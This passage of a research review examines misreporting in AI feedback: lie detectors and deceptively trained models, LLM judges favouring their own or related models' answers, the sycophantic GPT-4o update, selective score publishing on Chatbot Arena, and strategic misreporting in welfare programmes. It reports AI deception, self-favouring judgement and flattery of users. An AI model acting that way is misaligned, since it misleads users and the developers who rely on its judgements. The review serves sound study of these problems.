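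Lie detectors have had a similar problem with unfamiliar cases. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge whether an answer was a lie. Given one lie and one honest answer, the detectors rated the lie as more suspicious about 95% of the time for the kinds of lies they had trained on, but only about 70% to 75% of the time for new kinds, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models without this training often did better on the new kinds.

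Some of these results are hard to interpret because the test models may not have been lying. A model trained to make a false statement may come to believe it, or may repeat it by reflex. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively. In most families, they found little evidence that the models believed anything different from what they said. They therefore built 13 models of their own and used the models' written reasoning to verify that the models held the hidden beliefs.

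Training on falsehoods may not make a model generally dishonest either. Africa and Pfau (2026), in *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, trained models on their own persuasive but wrong conclusions about the gender of blog authors. These models usually scored almost the same on unrelated honesty tests as models trained on correct conclusions. The model that Qiu and colleagues repaired with peer prediction recovered most of its accuracy, so it had probably kept the knowledge it needed. Its earlier false answers may have come from a habit learned from 50,000 false examples rather than from an attempt to deceive.

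## Measurements of language models judging their own work

A language model used as a judge can mislead a developer even if nobody has trained or told it to deceive. Developers use language models to grade answers, select training data and compare models, so a judge often has to choose between its own answer and another model's. If it chooses its own 70 times out of 100, it may be biased, or those 70 answers may have been better. Self-preference means choosing its own answers more often than their quality justifies, so measuring it requires a separate estimate of how good the answers are.

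### Gold judgments

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, get this estimate from three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, whose majority verdict they call the gold judgment. Let $\delta$ be the quality of the judge's own answer minus that of the rival's, and let $b$ be the judge's bias towards its own. Under the Bradley-Terry model, their DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is

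$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\delta+b)-\sigma(\delta)\big], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The measure is the share of comparisons that the judge awards to itself minus the share that the gold judgments award to it. For instance, Qwen2.5 72B awarded itself 52.3% of its comparisons with Llama 3.1 70B. The gold judgments awarded it 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated itself, even though Llama awarded it only 50.0% on the same answers.

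The tests used 500 examples from each of three datasets, covering general instructions, translation and truthfulness. Small models had the highest scores. The 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 41.7 percentage points, and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. In a check on 100 instructions, the gold judgments agreed with human verdicts 74% of the time.

However, a judge can get a high DBG score without preferring its own answers if its judgments are inaccurate. A judge that chooses at random picks its own answers in half of all comparisons. If its answers win only 10% of those comparisons under the gold judgments, its score is 40 points.

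Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, correct measurements of self-preference for the judge's uncertainty. They take cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, and replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's. They measure self-preference as how much more likely the judge is to vote for its own worse answer than for the other model's. They applied this test to the set-ups of four earlier studies, with 16 models and nine datasets. On average, 89.6% of the self-preference originally measured came from the judges' uncertainty. In 44% of the experiments, the corrected bias was zero or negative, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

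The table shows their results for Qwen2.5 judges on general instructions, using data that Chen and colleagues had released.

| Judge's size (parameters) | Average probability of voting for its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
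| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest judges chose almost at random and treated poor answers alike, regardless of their source. After the correction, larger judges show more self-preference than smaller ones, which reverses the trend in the DBG scores. But the correction matches answers only on whether they lost, not on how badly. A strong model's losing answers are probably better than the average losing answer, so part of the larger judges' higher self-preference may still reflect the quality of their answers.

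### Human scores as the standard

People can also supply the standard, but they use rating scales differently from models. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, allow for this with a regression. Leaving out random error and a constant for each quality being rated, judge $j$ gives an answer with a human score of $S$ the score

$$\alpha_j+\beta_j S+\gamma_j\,\mathbf{1}[\text{own answer}]+\lambda_j\,\mathbf{1}[\text{answer from a related model}].$$

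Here $\alpha_j$ measures the judge's generosity, $\beta_j$ how closely it follows the human scores, $\gamma_j$ its self-preference and $\lambda_j$ its preference for other models from the same family. With $\alpha_j = 0$, $\beta_j = 0.8$ and $\gamma_j = 0.25$, an answer that people score at 0.5 gets 0.65 if it is the judge's own and 0.40 if it comes from an unrelated model.

Nine models answered 596 prompts, and both the models and trained human raters scored the 5,364 answers on qualities such as completeness and correctness. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low, mainly for faithfulness to the source text. The biases were around 0.02. Average scores mostly ran from 0.90 to 1.0, so a bias of that size is enough to change the order of two models with close scores.

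The human scores were noisy. When they don't reflect a real difference in quality, the regression can treat a strong model's advantage as self-preference and a weak model's disadvantage as bias against its own work. The results for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B fit that pattern, but they persisted when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with scores from models in other families.

Some newer models also appear to underrate their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, gave 20 models pairs of answers that two other models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. For each judge, they measured how often it chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer when neither was its own. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine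 favoured others' answers, and three scored close to zero. Scores ranged from +31 percentage points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The subtraction doesn't remove general preferences for a style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. A judge that favours short answers and also writes them will still choose its own more often than it chooses a designated answer from another source. Seven of the 20 models failed a basic test of judgement, picking the better answer less than 80% of the time when the difference was large, so the results for those seven are hard to interpret.

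### The same answer before different judges

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compares how a model ranks its own answer with how other models rank the same answer. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one. The paper measures bias as an answer's average rank from the seven other models minus its rank from the model that wrote it.

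All eight judges favoured their own answers, ranking them an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's result, combined with how often it ranked itself above each competitor, implies that its answers averaged about 1.7th place in its own rankings and 4.7th in the other judges' rankings. The effect was just as large when the judges had no scoring criteria, but about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, when they ranked simulated consultations with patients.

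The measure understates the bias of a model whose answers rank near the top. Claude Opus 5 had an effect of 0.97, but outside judges ranked its answers about second on average, so the effect could hardly have exceeded 1. Raw scores would have been more misleading. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside judges did, but it also scored competing answers harshly and so ranked its own above 94% of them.

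Hiding the models' names did not remove the bias. On 200 of the questions, it was slightly larger with the names hidden (1.24 places) than with them shown (1.15 places).

Comparing judges on the same answer rules out the simplest objection, that a model ranks its own answers highly only because they are good. It doesn't show which judge is right when they disagree. A model may have its own view of good medical advice and apply it both when it writes and when it judges. Doctors could say whether that view is mistaken, but they have not finished reviewing the answers.

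### Judging choices instead of prose

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, remove writing style from the comparison. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements, such as a character or an event, from a pool of 200 ready-made sentences. The same models then judged all 300 selections on a seven-point scale for originality, coherence and two other qualities.

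In blind judging, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 did so by 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for this and for each judge's severity, the average preference for a model's own selections was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 points when they left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

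The researchers then paired selections that a judge had scored about equally and added labels. Labeling a selection "your own" rather than another language model's raised its score by 0.43 points. The label had the same effect whether it was true or false, and all ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label.

### Why the results differ

The two blind results can both be right, because the judges saw different things. A medical answer reflects a model's wording, layout, choice of evidence and beliefs about medicine, while the story selections contained none of the models' own writing. The selections still had recognisable patterns, and a simple classifier correctly identified which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The judges didn't favour their own patterns on average, so the preference in the medical study probably depends on something in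 the text or in the models' medical beliefs.

Chae and colleagues also conclude that judges don't favour material because it is familiar. But the researchers shuffled the sentences before judging, so a judge's own selection may have been hardly easier to predict than any other. An average preference near zero can also hide opposite biases in different judges. When the researchers let the preference vary by judge, its standard deviation across judges was 0.41 to 0.63 points, about as large as the effect of the label.

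The labels were different. The doctors' questions came with model names, which help a judge favour itself only if it knows its own name. Those names may also remind it of a rival's reputation. The label "your own selection" makes the authorship clear. A label may also matter more when there is no correct answer. Nobody has separated these explanations, but an experiment could by putting both kinds of label on the same answers.

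### Preference for related models

Judges also favour answers from related models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open-weight models, with no judge rating its own text. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others makes strong families look biased. By this measure, the Qwen judge showed a gap of 16 points, with 62% support for Qwen answers and 46% for other families, while the Yi judge showed no gap. But both judges gave their own family's answers about 7.6 points more support than other judges gave the same answers. The average for all four families was 6.7 points, and controlling for human verdicts on a subset of the answers did not reduce the effect.

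In the medical study, too, judges placed their family's answers 1.27 places higher than unrelated judges did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes the model that wrote each answer. But if only that model favoured the answer, averaging in its sibling would have roughly halved the effect. The two averages together imply that the sibling raised the answer by about 1.15 places. A judge can therefore favour an answer without recognising it as its own work.

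Awuni and colleagues suggest that a model's writing is more predictable to related models. The judge gave each word or word fragment in a same-family answer about twice the probability it gave one in an answer from another family. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. That doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, because the same feature of an answer may make it predictable to the judge and earn it a high rating.

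### Tested remedies

Since hiding names does so little, researchers have tried disguising the text. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested five judges on reading-comprehension questions with known answers. Replacing two words of the judge's explanation with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise the answer as its own, and less likely to prefer that answer when it was wrong. They then had the judge rewrite the rival's answer in its own style, which should have hidden the authorship completely. Self-preference rose again, because the judge now chose the answer it agreed with.

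A judge that got a question wrong will tend to mark the right answer wrong, whoever wrote it. Disguising the author can't prevent this without changing what the answer says. Style also mattered, as the three larger judges were more likely to accept another model's correct answer when it came with an explanation they had written.

Having an outside model rewrite both answers worked better in the tests by Chen and colleagues. When it rewrote them in an "attractive" style, the DBG score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Training two models on the same data also reduced the scores, but it may only have led each model to favor the other's answers as well as its own.

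Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority verdict. This cut self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. Much of the gain came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 70%. Spiliopoulou and colleagues propose instead estimating each judge's bias by regression and subtracting it. A developer can do this with enough human scores, provided that new answers resemble the ones people scored.

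Using a panel of judges from different families reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In the medical study, the eight judges together ranked GPT-5.6 Sol slightly above Claude Sonnet 5, with average ranks of 4.30 and 4.39. Without each model's vote on its own answers, the averages would be about 4.67 and 4.47, which would put Sonnet ahead. Leaving out all judges related to either competitor would be safer still. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, 18.5% of verdicts changed when a panel that included a judge related to one competitor replaced a balanced panel. Some of those verdicts would have changed with any change of judges, since removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2% and 13% of verdicts.

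Every panel also needs the order of the answers swapped, as a separate precaution. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, the judges reversed 55% of their verdicts when the order changed, and the Gemma judge reversed 79%.

Mixed panels also can't correct a bias that all the judges share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that model judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same behaviour did not.

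### Bias without a stake

Most of this bias is probably not strategic reporting. The judges gained nothing when their own answers won, and many underrated themselves. When Chae and colleagues repeated their label experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall scores but lowered the feasibility scores, which a judge promoting its own work would be unlikely to do. But none of these studies varied what the judge stood to gain, so they can't rule out that a stake would make the bias worse.

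The right remedy depends on whether a judge that favours its own work is mistaken or lying. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with others that are equally good, and sincerely prefers its own 60% of the time. A rule that makes honesty the judge's best choice will get an honest report of that preference, and the learner will still wrongly conclude that the judge's answers are better. Training the judge to match trusted verdicts could help by improving its judgement rather than its incentives.

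A judge has a stake if it grades its own answers during training and the grades set its reward. Using a separate judge that doesn't learn from those rewards removes this stake, but not any bias the judge already has. More generally, *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that training can strengthen a model's biases when its own outputs make up the preference data.

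## Observations of feedback and scores in deployed systems

Although the truth is usually unknown in deployed systems, economists have measured misreporting in two large government programmes. Their methods show what evidence a company would need to conclude that its own raters are reporting strategically.

### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s Colombia began interviewing poorer households and scoring each family from 0 (poorest) to 100 on its housing, utilities, education and demographics. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. Local officials ran the interviews, and sometime after July 1997 they learned the exact formula. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million people. They found no reliable break at 47 in the scores from before 1998. From then on, noticeably more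 people scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap grew until 2003.

A change in the economy is unlikely to have caused the jump at 47. Scores from household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003, which did not affect anyone's benefits, had a smooth distribution with no such jump.

Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers to find out who was responsible. Most matched, so officials had rarely overwritten the final number, and any falsehood had to be in the answers. They then looked for families in the same town and month with almost identical answers. About 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers, and 97% of them scored below 47, compared with half of the people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them scored 31, and the same supervisor, coordinator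 and data-entry worker had handled every interview. Households also had a reason to lie, and there were stories of people hiding their possessions, but families lying separately would not have given the same answers.

Each of these tests can miss what the other finds. Looking for a jump at the cutoff of 47 doesn't reveal the 45,000 people with a score of 31, and looking for duplicates doesn't reveal an official who brings families under the cutoff with a different set of answers each time. Björkegren and colleagues cite an estimate by Camacho and Conover that the manipulation corresponded to 7% of the country's health and social security budget.

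The evidence on motive is indirect. The jump at 47 was larger in municipalities where mayoral elections were closer, which fits the theory that politicians were buying votes. Before politicians had the formula, many used a strategy that didn't require false answers. They held more interviews around election time, while people still believed that an interview was enough to qualify.

### Hidden televisions

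The Indonesian census experiment described earlier included a further step that separated lying from a real change in behaviour. *The (lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment, which was run with the government during its 2015 poverty census of 25 million households. The census asked about flat-screen televisions in randomly chosen provinces and about the number of rooms in the others. About six months later, households in the provinces asked about televisions were 16% less likely to report owning a flat-screen television in a separate national survey.

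Retailers' figures showed no fall in television sales, which suggests that people had not stopped buying televisions to stay eligible for benefits. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that at least 94% of the drop in reported ownership came from underreporting.

Lying gained these respondents nothing, because the agencies that selected beneficiaries couldn't see identifiable answers from the survey, and the television question never entered the benefits formula. They were responding to a stake they thought they had. A developer that sets aside some ratings as a clean benchmark therefore has to convince the raters that nothing depends on those ratings. People in the Colombian surveys may have understated what they owned for the same reason, but that wouldn't explain why the official scores jumped at 47 and the survey scores didn't.

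The effect on televisions had disappeared a year later, and the researchers found none for rooms, toilets or SIM cards. Unlike the Colombian officials, these households didn't know the formula and could only guess which answers mattered.

### Zara's stock requests

The evidence on Zara, the example that opened the first section, is weaker than its frequent use in the theoretical literature suggests. *Inventory Management of a Fast-Fashion Retail Network* (Caro and Gallien, 2007) describes how Zara used to distribute stock. Every week, store managers requested quantities without knowing how much the warehouse held, and a team there usually cut the requests to fit the available stock. Zara rewarded the managers mainly for their stores' sales.

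A manager has a reason to exaggerate. If ten stores each request the ten shirts they need and the warehouse has 80, cutting every request in proportion gives each store eight. A manager who asks for 13 while the others ask for ten gets about ten.

Caro and Gallien "believe" that managers frequently asked for more than they needed. They infer this from the incentives, not from a comparison of requests with needs. Huang and colleagues state the claim as fact, citing a later paper on the same project.

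Zara replaced the old process with one that calculates shipments by computer. *Zara Uses Operations Research to Reengineer Its Global Distribution Process* reports that this raised sales by 3–4% in a controlled field experiment. That figure doesn't measure the effect of managers' exaggeration, because the new process also took account of how missing sizes affect sales and could have raised sales even if every manager had been honest.

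### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes sycophancy in a ChatGPT model partly to user ratings. An update had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

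Even a modest weight on user ratings could make training favour flattery. If a flattering answer scores 0.2 points lower than a frank one on the main signal and 0.6 points higher on user ratings, training favours flattery once the ratings have more than a quarter of the total weight. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites earlier research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views. This can happen without dishonest ratings, because users who give such an answer a thumbs-up may be truthfully reporting that they liked it.

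OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem. The company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared them with other users on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Users' liking for flattery would have raised those measures, just as it had raised the training reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model because users had responded well. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

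OpenAI has a stake in how people judge the episode, although its admission that it overrode its own testers reflects poorly on it. A bigger limitation is that nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately.

### Choosing which scores to publish

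Developers also use public votes to advertise their models. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. The resulting ranking is highly influential in the industry and the press.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that the site had let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta privately tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

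Testing many versions and choosing the one with the highest score can inflate that score even if every voter is honest. Suppose the 27 versions are equally good, and chance gives each one's score a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will then be about 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ in quality, so part of the advantage from testing many of them is genuine. Discarding the old votes and collecting new ones on the chosen version would remove the part due to luck.

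New votes wouldn't remove the advantage of having learned Arena voters' preferences. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received less than a third combined. When the researchers experimentally raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that resembles the Arena's own prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A model can improve its score on such a test by matching Arena voters' preferences without getting better at anything else.

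The operators rejected the charge of unfairness, saying that all developers were welcome to submit models for testing and that some chose to submit more. If the invitation was as open as they say, that answers the complaint about access, but a score picked from 27 is still biased upwards, even if every developer is free to pick one this way. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score, including those from private tests, and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three.

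The paper discloses that many of its authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. Their stake is a reason for caution about the paper's judgements of fairness, but it matters less for the count of private versions, which others can check.

Voters can also distort the ranking, and researchers have studied how they might do so by voting for a favoured model. Checking for suspicious votes wouldn't reveal what Singh and colleagues found, because the developers in their study selected among real scores.

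### Raters without a settled opinion

Bad feedback may also come from people who have no settled opinion to misreport. As the first section explained, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many raters are in this position. Someone who has to score two routine greetings, for instance, may give a number only because the form requires one. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially unrelated answers.

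Two raters can also disagree because they understand the question differently. For example, one may take "helpful" to mean informative while the other takes it to mean comforting. Each may give the same answer every time, so repeating the question won't reveal the problem.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their argument applies mainly to contested or unfamiliar questions of value, where a rater with a political aim also has the most reason to lie. Evidence that ratings on such questions are poor therefore doesn't favour unstable preferences over lying as the explanation, or the reverse.

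Their tests for a genuine preference include asking again later, rewording the question and checking whether the answers fit the rater's related opinions. A determined liar could pass all of these. Their test of whether ratings predict what people choose is more promising, because a rater who rewards slanted answers about taxes may still want an accurate one when filling in their own tax return.

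### Raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that the conditions of the work can change what raters reward. Someone who has spent weeks reading distressing material might start to prefer warmer, more reassuring answers. If $s$ is the rater's state and $r(a\mid s)$ is the score that a rater in that state would give answer $a$, the share of comparisons that $a$ wins against $b$ is an average over states:

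$$\bar p = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a\mid s)-r(b\mid s))}}\right].$$

As with other errors, more data won't remove a shift that pushes many raters the same way.

Suppose raters choose the warmer of two answers 50% of the time when rested and 70% of the time when distressed, and 40% of the labels come from distressed raters. The warmer answer then wins 58% of comparisons. It would also win 58% if 16% of raters always chose it to steer the model and everyone else split evenly. Better working conditions would help only in the first case.

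So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content, and less from those who compare answers. They suggest the effect could carry over when the same workers do both jobs.

### What people say they want

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) shows why a developer who tried to detect strategic raters by comparing their stated values with the answers they reward would wrongly accuse many honest raters. The study used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 participants first said how much various qualities mattered to them, such as being factual or creative. They then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models, usually comparing several answers to the same prompt.

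The survey never asked about length, formatting or the language of refusals, but these were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text-based measures of the qualities it did ask about. People who gave a quality high priority didn't favour answers that scored higher on the text-based measure of it, but they did favour answers from models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality. Part of the gap between what people said they valued and how they rated answers may therefore come from the researchers' measures, and dishonesty isn't needed to explain any of it.

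Specific requests were more informative than general priorities. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who asked for longer ones gave it more.

The participants also differed in stable ways, but half of them had six conversations or fewer, too few to estimate their individual tastes well. Using personal information improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of the participants as a group. A developer trying to identify individual strategic raters from a few ratings each would face the same shortage of data.

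### Finding the careful users

If much of the problem is carelessness, a developer can look for the users who pay attention. *Users as Annotators*, which the section on preference feedback mentioned briefly, does this by showing people answers from two models when the developer already knows which is stronger. It assumes that user $j$ picks the stronger model's answer with probability

$$\frac12+\eta_j\left(\mu-\frac12\right),$$

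where $\mu$ is how often a fully attentive person would pick it and $\eta_j$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If $\mu$ is 70%, someone who picks the stronger model 60% of the time has an attentiveness of 0.5. The method estimates this number for every user and drops the labels of those below a chosen level.

The developer can't separate the quality gap from the users' attention using clicks alone, so they need an outside estimate of $\mu$. A 60% rate could mean a fully attentive user sees a small gap ($\mu = 0.6$) or a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 sees a very large one ($\mu = 1$). The paper suggests having engineers or language experts label a few dozen examples.

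Classifying one person also takes many clicks. With $\mu$ at 70%, an attentive user picks the stronger model 14 times out of 20 on average, but someone clicking at random will do at least as well about 6% of the time.

The filter discards the votes of people who sincerely prefer the weaker model's style, because they look like random clickers. It also tends to remove users who reward flattery if the weaker model flatters more, and to keep them if the stronger model does.

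### What the records leave out

The Colombian and Indonesian researchers could identify misreporting because what people could gain by lying, or thought they could, had changed. They also had figures from outside the system, such as television sales. Developers seldom have either kind of evidence about their raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the preference datasets open to researchers usually contain the prompts, answers and choices, and often the times. They don't reliably identify the rater, and they usually omit what else that person had been reading or how long they had been working.

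Raters' choices seldom reveal their motives, so the number of known cases of strategic rating is a minimum and depends on how hard anyone has looked. A developer that has never caught a strategic rater may have none or may lack a way to detect them.

None of these studies measured how common strategic rating is in RLHF data. The one-in-ten figure in the earlier examples is an assumption, and the true share of strategic raters could be far lower, or higher on a few contested subjects.

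A developer could estimate how having a stake affects raters' choices by copying the Indonesian design. The developer would tell a random half of its raters that their choices will train a public assistant, tell the rest that theirs will not, and keep both promises. This would work only if the raters believed what they were told, and the Indonesian households' answers suggest that they might not.

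Raters might also just take more care when their choices matter. To tell whether raters are being more careful or trying to steer the assistant, the developer could include contested questions with known answers, some favouring each political side. More careful raters would make fewer mistakes in both directions, while raters trying to steer would make more mistakes in favour of their own side.
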